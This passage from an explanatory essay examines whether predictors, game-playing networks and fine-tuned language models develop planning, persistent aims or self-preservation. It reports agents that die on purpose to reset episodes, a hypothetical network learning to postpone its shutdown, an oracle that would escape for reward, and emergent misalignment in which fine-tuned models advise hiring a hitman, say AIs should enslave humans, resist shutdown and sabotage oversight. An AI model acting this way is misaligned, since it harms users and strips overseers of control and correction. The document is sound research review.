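The predictor doesn't need to plan for any of this to happen. In the supervised test, the trained predictor was a pair of adjustable numbers. If the experimenters had reversed the link between the targets, the predictor would have kept making the same false prediction until further training changed it. By the outward definition, the goal-directed part was the selection process, which kept finding learners with easier targets. A larger network under the same selection might develop internal planning, but these experiments don't test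 that.

Predictions can also do harm without having been selected for their influence. Krueger and colleagues describe a medical model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Their risk was lower because doctors had treated them more aggressively, so using the prediction to justify less treatment would have put them in danger. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, lists work on monitoring risk models whose predictions affect outcomes and on estimating a prediction's influence without a randomised trial. Measuring that influence is a necessary first step, but finding it doesn't show that training rewarded it.

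### Acting to avoid surprise

Some systems are designed to reduce error by changing the world. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, the basis of active inference, describes living things as minimising surprise through both perception and action. "Free energy" here is a quantity that is never smaller than surprise and is easier to calculate, so keeping it low also keeps surprise low.

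*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the best-known objection, that animals don't spend their lives in dark, quiet rooms. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has revived the objection.

Friston's defenders reply that surprise depends on what an animal's model leads it to expect. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how unpredictable the surroundings are from how unlikely they are under a particular model. Suppose an animal's built-in model assigns a 99% probability to being well fed and 1% to being hungry. Being well fed then has a surprise of about 0.01 bits, and being hungry about 6.6 bits. In a room without food, hunger soon becomes easy to predict, but it stays surprising under this model, so the animal leaves. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a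 bat might be content in a dark room where a human wouldn't be.

This answers the objection, but much of the explanation then depends on what the model expects. A review of the book *Active Inference* acknowledges that what an organism minimises has to be worked out case by case. We can't predict whether an agent will seek or avoid the dark room without knowing its expectations.

Natural selection gave animals some of those expectations, including the aversion to dehydration, which fits Zador and LeCun's account of where animal drives come from. A machine built to expect a charged battery might work hard to keep it charged, while one without that expectation would need some other reason to do so. Reducing surprise therefore doesn't create a survival drive by itself, but designers could give a machine one by choosing what it expects.

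### Staying alive in Tetris and Doom

In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built agents that learn to avoid surprise without being told which situations are good. A model estimates how likely each situation is, given what the agent has encountered so far in the episode. The agent's reward is the logarithm of that probability, so less surprising situations give a higher reward. The model updates after each step, so what the agent does now affects what will count as familiar later.

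The method works best where problems arise without the agent causing them. In a small version of *Tetris*, pieces keep falling and fill the board unless the player clears rows. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly and stopped losing, matching an agent rewarded directly for avoiding defeat. In the shooting game *Doom*, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. Agents rewarded for seeking novelty did worse at these tasks, and a humanoid trained that way jumped off the cliff.

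In another game, the agent could escape its pursuers by finding doors that led to a safe room. The doors' locations changed from one episode to the next, and searching for them exposed the agent to unfamiliar sights. With an added bonus for exploration, it learned to accept more surprise early on to have much less later. This behavior is goal-directed by the outward definition, because the agent still reached safety when the route changed.

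Whether the agents also preserved themselves depended on what happened after they died. In *Doom*, they learned to die as quickly as possible when death ended the episode, because the next episode returned them to a familiar starting position. Berseth and colleagues had to make them invulnerable during training to stop this. In *Tetris*, an agent could keep the board predictable by stacking pieces in a single tower until it lost. The researchers therefore made a loss reset the board instead of ending the episode.

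The agents preserved familiar conditions, which sometimes looked like self-preservation, especially when the humanoid kept its simulated body from falling. But they gave up their lives in the game when that brought familiar conditions back, and losing didn't switch off or modify the learning program. A real robot trained this way might resist a shutdown that disrupted its surroundings, or seek one that always returned it to the same quiet starting point.

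The experiments also don't show that error-reduction training produces such behaviour. Error reduction trains the model of familiar situations, but reinforcement learning trains the part that acts, using the consequences of its actions. Without that part, the model would only estimate how unusual a situation was. Even the complete agent may learn very little in a quiet environment, where doing almost nothing keeps surprise low, a practical example of the dark-room objection. Berseth and colleagues expected it to do badly in most Atari games for this reason.

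### Scoring answers that nobody reads

If developers must reward a predictor according to what happens after it answers, they can still prevent the answer from affecting the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. The oracle answers a question, such as how likely a bank run is.
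2. With a small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer only afterwards.

Suppose 20% of banks suffer runs when the newspaper publishes no forecast. The oracle can earn reward only when its answer isn't published, so its best answer is 20%. If the newspaper does publish that answer, the share of banks suffering runs rises to 26%. The forecast still influences readers, but the oracle can't gain reward from that influence.

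Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When an erasure hid the forecast from investors, each company earned a fixed profit. When investors saw the forecast, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A company that earned 6 when the forecast was hidden therefore earned 7.8 when investors saw a forecast of 6. The network's error went to zero on the hidden forecasts but not on the published ones. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct for that company, but the network's training did not reward it for making that forecast.

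It can be useful to forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a warning about a future danger should ideally lead people to act and so prove false. An oracle rewarded when its published forecasts come true might avoid useful warnings, or phrase them so vaguely that they come true anyway. A counterfactual oracle would have no such incentive, since it describes what would happen if nobody received the warning.

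The design has practical drawbacks. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle gets one training example per hundred questions. The automatic check also needs a real outcome to measure, so asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment even when the oracle's answer stays hidden. People also can't respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

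The 2021 design has the system plan as if no one would ever read its answer, so real answers don't have to be hidden. This removes the waiting, but the imagined world has to be accurate enough to be useful.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe. This limits how it can affect its readers, but giving an answer can still make it come true. For example, naming a share as the one that will rise most may persuade investors to buy it. Splitting a long answer between two such oracles can bring back the original danger, because halves that are harmless separately may form a harmful message together.

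Both designs assume a worst case in which the oracle maximises reward, can be arbitrarily intelligent and would escape if that increased its reward. They are ways of handling such a system, and don't show that training a predictor would produce one. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid creating such a system by training a predictor that never develops preferences.

### Predictors that do not recognise themselves

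A predictor might also be unable to steer events because it doesn't know which ones its own answers cause. *Predictions & Self-awareness* compares this with the mirror test, which checks whether an animal recognises its reflection. The essay argues that animals pass by matching the reflection to a sense of self that evolution gave them. A predictor could find descriptions of itself in its data, but without an inborn sense of self it would have nothing to match them to. The essay considers the risk of self-recognition low but doesn't claim that pure predictors are completely safe.

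In the bank example, suppose such a predictor learns from old newspapers that the chance of a bank run depends on what the newspaper's AI announces, but doesn't identify that AI as itself. If it expects the AI to announce 80%, it calculates a 74% chance of a run and outputs 74%. Its expectation was wrong, because it is the AI. As it gets better at predicting "the newspaper's AI", its expectation and its output converge at 50%. It can reach this honest forecast without recognising itself, but it has no reason to compare the effects of announcing 0% and 100%, because it treats the announcement as somebody else's.

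A predictor that didn't recognize itself would be unable to steer the world deliberately, but an outer training loop could still select for influence. The two-number predictor in Krueger and colleagues' test had no model of itself or anything else, yet population-based training still selected for its influence on later data.

The protection may also be hard to maintain in broadly trained systems. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some AI systems can detect when people are evaluating them, which requires at least some information about their own situation. A model could get that information without an inborn sense of self. It could learn that a named system's answers affect later events, and then learn from its instructions that it is that system.

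## Whether networks trained on one task learn to plan and hold goals

Much of the disagreement so far is about what training produces inside a network, which researchers can now partly check by examining the network's internal activity. Networks that play a single game are good subjects because researchers know the right moves and can compare them with that activity.

Such an experiment might find any of three things that people often treat as the same. A network plans within a task if it works out future steps and those steps affect what it does now. It has a persistent aim if it keeps heading for the same outcome when the situation changes. It has a concern for its own continuation if it represents being switched off or modified, and this affects its choices. None of these guarantees the next; for example, a chess program could calculate a checkmate six moves ahead without having an aim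 that lasts beyond the game.

### Grandmaster chess from an engine's scores

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained chess networks purely by reducing their prediction error. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced about 15 billion examples. Their largest network, with 270 million weights, receives a position and a possible move, and predicts which of 128 equal bands Stockfish's estimate falls in. To play a game, a few lines of code run the network on every legal move and pick the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

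Stockfish searches through future positions to make its estimates, but the network has no search code. It still reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, and 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, so memorization can't explain the puzzle score.

The program wins from many positions it has never encountered, so its behaviour is goal-directed by the outward definition. But it sometimes failed to finish games it had almost won. The training data gave every forced checkmate a score of 100%, so a checkmate in three moves scored no higher than one in five. The network also evaluated each position afresh, with no record of its previous moves and no plan carried over from them, so it could start on one winning line, switch to another, and eventually draw or even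 lose. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by consulting Stockfish whenever the five best moves all scored above 99%.

The study doesn't establish how the network makes its forecasts. It might look ahead internally or rely on a huge stock of patterns.

### Looking ahead inside Leela

To find out which of these a strong chess network does, researchers have to examine its internal computations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this for the network in Leela Chess Zero, another leading engine. Leela normally combines its network with search code, as AlphaGo Zero does. The researchers removed the search and studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. They tested it on about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker network couldn't, because simple patterns were less likely to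 be enough to solve these.

In each puzzle the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the player's second move while it is still choosing the first. Jenner and colleagues tested this in three ways:

1. They swapped part of the network's internal activity. Leela keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. The researchers changed a small detail of the board, ran the network on the altered position, and copied the numbers for one square into a run on the original. When they chose the square where the player's second move would land, the odds of the correct first move fell by a factor of about 6.6 on average. That is enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Most other squares mattered far less.
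2. They cut a connection. One part of the network carries information from the landing square of the second move back to that of the first. Setting a single number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers, could lower the correct move's probability from 50% to 18%. The effect was at least this strong in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
3. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's internal numbers. It identified the player's second move 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they tried the same thing on a network with random weights.

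The probe alone would be weak evidence, because a network can hold information that it never uses. The other two tests show that Leela's choice of move depends on this information. Together, the three tests are strong evidence of planning on hard puzzles, though not in every position. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), Cruz found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead (counting both players' moves) and along alternative lines, but that its look-ahead varies a lot between positions.

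The finding is more relevant to error reduction because the network learned to match the results of searches that an earlier model had run while playing games. Its own moves didn't affect its training targets, whereas AlphaGo Zero's did. So error reduction can produce internal planning. But every target came from a program that plans, so learning to do something similar would help the network match them. This doesn't apply to a forecasting network trained on records of past weather.

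Even if a network contains a planner, the planner may not determine the network's output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would output after each layer if the later layers did nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the winning move but the network's final output was a different move. Almost half of these wins ended in checkmate.

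Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead was working normally. The later layers had overridden it with a preference for safe play, and 87% of the rejected solutions involved sacrificing a piece. Weakening that preference inside the network recovered 71.7% of them. The search that supplied Leela's training targets would have put about 93% of its weight on the right move, so the training objective did not cause the errors. The network had probably learned a habit that works in ordinary games and applied it to puzzles where it fails.

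In Leela, the internal search is one influence among several on the network's output, and a habit can override it. This complicates the worry about learned optimisers, because people who have that worry usually assume that such a search decides what the network does. Tests of behaviour alone can also miss what a network has worked out, since Leela internally solved some problems that it then answered wrongly.

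### A planner that nobody built

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one sits on a target. One careless push can make a level impossible to finish, so planning helps a lot. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning over 250 million moves. The network had no built-in search code or model of how the game works, but it did have an internal memory, which it updated three times before each move.

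Bush and colleagues counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Drawn on the board, these readings formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. When a short route was blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one. Making the player stand still for five moves gave the network 15 extra updates, and its plans improved.

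The researchers then edited the network's plans. They built 200 levels, each with a short path and a long one, and changed the network's internal numbers to mark the short path as somewhere the player would never step. The player took the long path in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they edited. Random edits of similar strength succeeded about 30% of the time. Edits to a box's route succeeded less often, in 56% to 81% of attempts, but still far more often than random ones.

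In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how a network of this kind makes its plans. It has groups of internal numbers for the different directions, and a high number at a square means a box on that square will move in that group's direction. The weights connecting these numbers encode how each push changes a box's position, so they form part of a model of the game. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a route and erase its last few steps, so another route can form.

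This is the closest any of these networks comes to meeting the inward definition of goal-directed behaviour. The aim is also fairly robust. Bush and colleagues found that the network still made plans when they added boxes and targets or made walls appear and disappear, and even when the board had no player.

None of this involves concern for the network's own continuation. The network predicts where a figure in the game will walk, and removing that figure from the board does nothing to the network. The network was also trained by reinforcement learning, so the study can't show that training to reduce error would have produced the same planner.

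### An optimiser inside a predictor

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, give the clearest example of training to reduce error producing an optimiser when the training data contained none to copy. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next item in sequences of numbers. Each sequence followed its own randomly chosen rule, so the network couldn't rely on memorised rules and had to work out each one from the items it had already seen, without any change to its weights.

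A much simplified version shows what they found inside. Suppose a sequence begins 1, 2, 4, and the network has to find the number, Φ, that turns each item into the next. It could start with Φ = 0 and repeatedly apply this correction:

new Φ = old Φ + 0.1 × the sum of (error × input)

The initial predictions for the second and third items are both 0, so the errors are 2 and 4. The inputs were 1 and 2, so the first correction is 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, which raises Φ to 1. The next two corrections raise Φ to 1.5 and then 1.75. Over the three corrections, the prediction for the fourth item goes from 4 to 6 to 7, approaching 8.

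This is the same rule that trained the one-weight predictor in the introduction, but here it runs inside a network that has finished training. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one simplified layer can carry out a step of the rule, and found that single-layer networks learned to do so almost exactly. In deeper networks, the estimate improved from layer to layer. As sequences got longer, a standard seven-layer transformer's error fell in almost the same way as the error from seven steps of a more elaborate version of the rule.

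A trained predictor can therefore contain its own process for reducing errors, although the one-weight predictor doesn't. An earlier paper, *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), argued that training a network to predict correctly is enough to produce such a process. The result fits the definition of a learned optimiser because the network adjusts Φ to score well on an internal objective.

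But the objective is only to fit the numbers seen so far. The network takes no actions, and its estimate of the rule is useless for the next sequence. The word "optimiser" covers both this and an agent scheming to escape, so researchers can't infer much about danger from finding one until they know what it optimises. According to the review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), the evidence is overwhelming for simple learning tasks, but researchers have done very little to test more complex ones.

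### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models aren't narrow, but they produce text one word at a time, which raises the related question of whether they plan ahead. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Patterns of activity for "rabbit" and "habit" had appeared at the line break, before the model began the second line.

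When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also inserted patterns for other words in 25 poems, and the line ended with the matching word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) offers a test for this kind of planning. Some part of the network must encode a later word, and suppressing that part must change the words leading up to that word. A model that selects a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line would fail this test.

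Newer work suggests that such planning is common but takes different forms. *What's the plan?* uses simpler methods on many models and reports that researchers can change a coming rhyme by adjusting a model's internal activity. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui studied three families of open models. They could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three, more easily in larger models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. The other models may store their plans elsewhere. Ma and Rui cite another 2026 study, which found that most open models of up to 30 billion weights store the plan at the last word of the previous line.

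The Anthropic result doesn't establish that next-word prediction alone taught the model to plan. In an online discussion of it, *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one reader objected that no publicly available model is trained only to predict the next word. Chris Olah, who leads this research at Anthropic, replied that the phrase partly refers to how models generate text, one word at a time. Planning would still help a model predict human writing, since poets choose their words to reach a rhyme. The planning in these experiments covers a line of verse, and nobody tested whether any goal lasts beyond the poem.

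### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on persistent aims uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the monsters skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

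Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. The reward was correct, but in training, reaching the coin and running to the right earned the same points, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals.

Counting how often an agent gets the coin can hide the failure. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, since the coin often lies in the path of any agent running right. The first agent could have scored higher because it was better at dodging monsters and lava.

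The learned aim also differed between two parts of the agent, an "actor" that chose its moves and a "critic" that predicted its future reward. The critic gave its highest values near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the actor had shared the critic's target, it would have stopped there, but it ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Its behaviour fits "keep moving right", which might need only a set of reflexes. Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate a learned optimiser, so the agent had a persistent aim, but there is no evidence that it planned.

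Another of their games is more relevant to survival. The agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. It had come to pursue keys for their own sake, rather than as a means of opening chests. Similarly, an agent that had always benefited from staying switched on might continue to do so when it no longer helped, but this experiment didn't test that.

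These agents all learned by reinforcement learning, but the ambiguity could mislead an imitation learner too, because recordings of people running to a coin on the right would fit both aims equally well. More varied training greatly reduces the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made Langosco's agent much more likely to go for it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

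### Why a chess network can't represent its own shutdown

| Study | Training | Planning within the task | Persistent aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, chess | Error reduction | Not examined | Weak: it can let a won game slip |
| Jenner and colleagues, chess | Error reduction on search results | Yes, on hard puzzles | Not tested |
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, within Sokoban |
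| Von Oswald and colleagues, sequences | Error reduction | No, but it contains an optimiser | No |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, rhymes | Next-word prediction and later training | Yes, over one line | Not tested |
| Langosco and colleagues, CoinRun | Reinforcement learning | Not examined | Yes, but not the intended one |

None of these studies was designed to look for a goal of self-preservation, and none found one. The chess networks' inputs and outputs are enough to rule out such a goal in their case.

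As noted in the introduction, nothing in an ordinary chess engine's search represents being unplugged. A trained network needs a separate argument, because it can learn things that nobody programmed. Leela's network receives twelve maps of the board, one for each type of piece on each side, along with details such as castling rights. It returns a probability for each legal move and the chances of a win, draw or loss. If the same position comes up on an ordinary day and again a minute before somebody pulls the plug, the network receives the same numbers and gives the same answer.

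The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained similarly lacks some of the information it needs for chess itself. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network receives only the current position and can't tell whether it has occurred before, so Ruoss and colleagues had to add code to check for repetitions. The network also receives no information about its power supply, so it can't take that into account either.

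Giving the network information about a coming shutdown wouldn't be enough to make it self-preserving. Suppose engineers add an input that is 1 when a shutdown is coming and 0 otherwise, and keep training the network to match Stockfish's scores. The best move is the same in both cases, so using the new input would never reduce the error, and training would not favor any behavior that depends on it.

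The shutdown also has to affect the training result. Suppose the engineers switch to reinforcement learning and score any game interrupted by a shutdown as zero. The network might learn to try to win quickly when the warning appears. It would be responding to the shutdown but not resisting it, since none of its moves can affect whether it is shut down.

Now suppose the network can press a button that postpones the shutdown. Pressing it would lead to more wins, as blocking the plug did for the chess robot in the introduction. Training would therefore reinforce pressing the button, which would be self-preserving behaviour. It might still be a simple habit, like running to the right in CoinRun. The network would be planning only if it predicted how shutdown would affect its future games and pressed the button because of that prediction.

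To become self-preserving, a narrow predictor needs information about its own operation, training that depends on whether it keeps running, and an action that affects whether it keeps running. Each of these additions makes it less like a narrow predictor. A language model in a scaffold starts much closer to meeting these requirements, because its training text includes writing about switching machines off and its tools may let it act on the computer it runs on.

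## Whether narrow training stays narrow

A developer who wants a narrow module, such as one that only reviews computer code, can train a new network only on code reviews or take a general language model and train it further on them, which is called fine-tuning. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) note in *On the creation of narrow AI* that most specialised models today come from fine-tuning. Either method could supply the services in Drexler's model, but they carry different risks, because fine-tuning a general model on one small task has sometimes changed its behaviour on unrelated subjects.

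### Insecure code and bad advice

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. This was ordinary error reduction, with the flawed code as the target. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

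The fine-tuned GPT-4o also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user complained about their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman, and when asked about AI, it answered that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues compared the model that learned from insecure code with three others. One learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class. None of the three became misaligned in a similar way. The third comparison is the most informative because the code was the same, and it led the researchers to suggest that the apparent intent behind the training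 answers matters as well as their content.

The effect also appeared in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had not yet learned to follow instructions or behave safely. Every stage of that version's training reduced prediction errors, so an error-reducing objective doesn't guarantee that narrow training will have narrow effects. This test was less clear than the others because the model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to place their questions inside a programming task.

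Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and "non-goal-directed". A model that recommends a hitman to one user and praises Nazi ideology to another isn't working towards any particular outcome. Most of the tests also collect only single answers, so they can't show whether a model would keep pursuing a goal when it met an obstacle. Emergent misalignment is good evidence that the effects of fine-tuning can spread beyond the training task, but much weaker evidence that fine-tuning creates goals.

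### How reliably it happens

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the questions. Betley and colleagues found almost no effect in weaker models, but GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time. GPT-4o did so 20% of the time on their main questions, which they had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% of the time on a longer list they had fixed in advance.

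In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with 240 prompts, including some about self-preservation. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models showed it consistently. Both had more than 200 billion weights.

They also found that most of the harm appeared late in training. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, stopping after 8 of 40 steps preserved 93% of the new coding skill with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early could have prevented the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. Betley and colleagues were less optimistic about early stopping, because the skill and the misalignment kept growing together in their 32-billion-weight Qwen model. Whether stopping early works may therefore depend on the model.

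Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets each. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour on questions outside the training subject, and measured how far each rate rose as a share of how far it could have risen:

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If harmful answers rose from 20% to 60%, for example, the score would be 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Because of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, fine-tuning changed less of its network than it did in the other models, which may explain the near-zero score. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

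Minor features of the data can matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after seeing a few good examples. Much of this recovery depended on response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

### Cheating at harmless tasks

Narrow training can cause broader misalignment even when the examples contain nothing harmful. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of cheating at harmless tasks, where an answer satisfies the scoring method but not its purpose. The models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and in some tests they also resisted shutdown. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the misalignment was weak or absent in two smaller Qwen models.

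Of the results on emergent misalignment, the resistance to shutdown comes closest to a survival drive, since none of the training examples was about staying switched on. But the models had already learned from human writing, which includes stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. The experiment therefore can't show that learning to cheat would make a network resist shutdown if it had never encountered such stories.

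Training models to cheat on real coding problems produced a milder result. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI report that these models showed more deception and more sabotage of human oversight, but no broad misalignment on the main test.

### Characters learned from human writing

Wang and colleagues also proposed the leading explanation for emergent misalignment. To predict human writing, a model has to learn how different kinds of people write, including cruel and dishonest ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers may then strengthen a character that the model can already imitate.

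Researchers studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many patterns. They looked for patterns that became more active after fine-tuning on bad answers, and tested 1,000 of them by adding each one to the original model's activity. The pattern with the strongest effect was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

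A simple calculation shows why a few bad answers might have such broad effects. Suppose a model treats its answers as coming from either a careful assistant (99% probability) or a reckless one (1%). The careful assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time and the reckless one 80% of the time. One insecure answer raises the probability of the reckless assistant to about 45%, and a second raises it to more than 98%. A reckless assistant would also give bad advice about health and marriage, so the model's answers change on those subjects too. If the user had asked for insecure code, both assistants would have written it, and the probabilities would barely have changed.

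Training may have a similar result, although it adjusts weights without carrying out this calculation explicitly. Strengthening the reckless character makes the bad training answers more probable, which reduces the error. Nothing in the training data penalises the model for being reckless in other areas.

A model could instead learn to be reckless only about code. Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated this in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). According to *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), they found that a model can learn the narrow solution only if training adds a penalty for straying from the original model. The broad solution is also more efficient and more stable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by varying how quickly a model learned risky financial advice. None of their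 schedules greatly reduced harm elsewhere while teaching the advice equally well.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides more evidence. Nadaf had a 14-billion-weight Qwen model process identical responses twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. He used the difference in the model's activity to identify a small set of internal directions before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the identified directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

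These results strongly suggest that the directions matter, but blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the experiment doesn't show how to teach that task without causing broader misalignment. Nadaf also did not reproduce the earlier result comparing intentional and unrequested flaws. Models trained on insecure code presented as educational gave slightly more misaligned answers than models trained on insecure code with no explanation.

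The characters probably come from ordinary human writing. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for text related to the patterns behind emergent misalignment, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and the harmful use of power. This may explain a result in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), where models became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning whether or not the researchers had filtered text about AI from the training data or added favourable examples. Removing every villain from the training data would be much harder, and would make a model worse at predicting what people write.

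### Closeness to the training examples

The strongest challenge to this explanation is *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026). They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each test question was from the average training question. After fine-tuning, closer questions got more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that were only told to act evil showed almost no such pattern on average, though results varied widely between models.

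The format of the training data also mattered. Presenting bad medical advice as computer code made it less likely to cause misalignment, and changes of this kind reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. No single internal pattern explained every case. When the researchers took a misalignment pattern from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model's share of misaligned answers rose from about 4% to 15%.

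These findings count against the idea that fine-tuning replaces a model's whole character. They are compatible with a weaker version, that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful character mostly in situations that resemble the training examples. The weaker version is more encouraging for developers because they could use it to predict where the harm will appear.

Fine-tuning can also reverse misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Afterward, about 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. A developer who notices the problem can therefore often fix it with little extra training, but may not notice it if the model performs well at its narrow task.

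### A test without human writing

All these models had learned from human writing, so the experiments can't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of what the models had read. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating them by using an artificial language. Its sentences consist of abstract steps, and each step can be written as many different strings of symbols. A "domain" determines which steps can follow one another, and a "task" determines which steps belong in the answer.

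The researchers trained a small network from scratch to give the usual answers in every combination of domain and task, then retrained it to give the alternative answers in a single combination. For one task, the usual answer was the last step in a sequence and the alternative was the first. The researchers labelled the alternative "misaligned", but it was no more harmful than the usual answer.

The alternative answers spread to other combinations of task and domain, and more easily to the same task in a different domain than to a different task. They spread more widely from tasks the network had learned well. Askin and colleagues also found that misalignment in ordinary language models spread more within a task than within a subject. Training on bad medical advice, for instance, affected financial advice more than it affected medical summaries.

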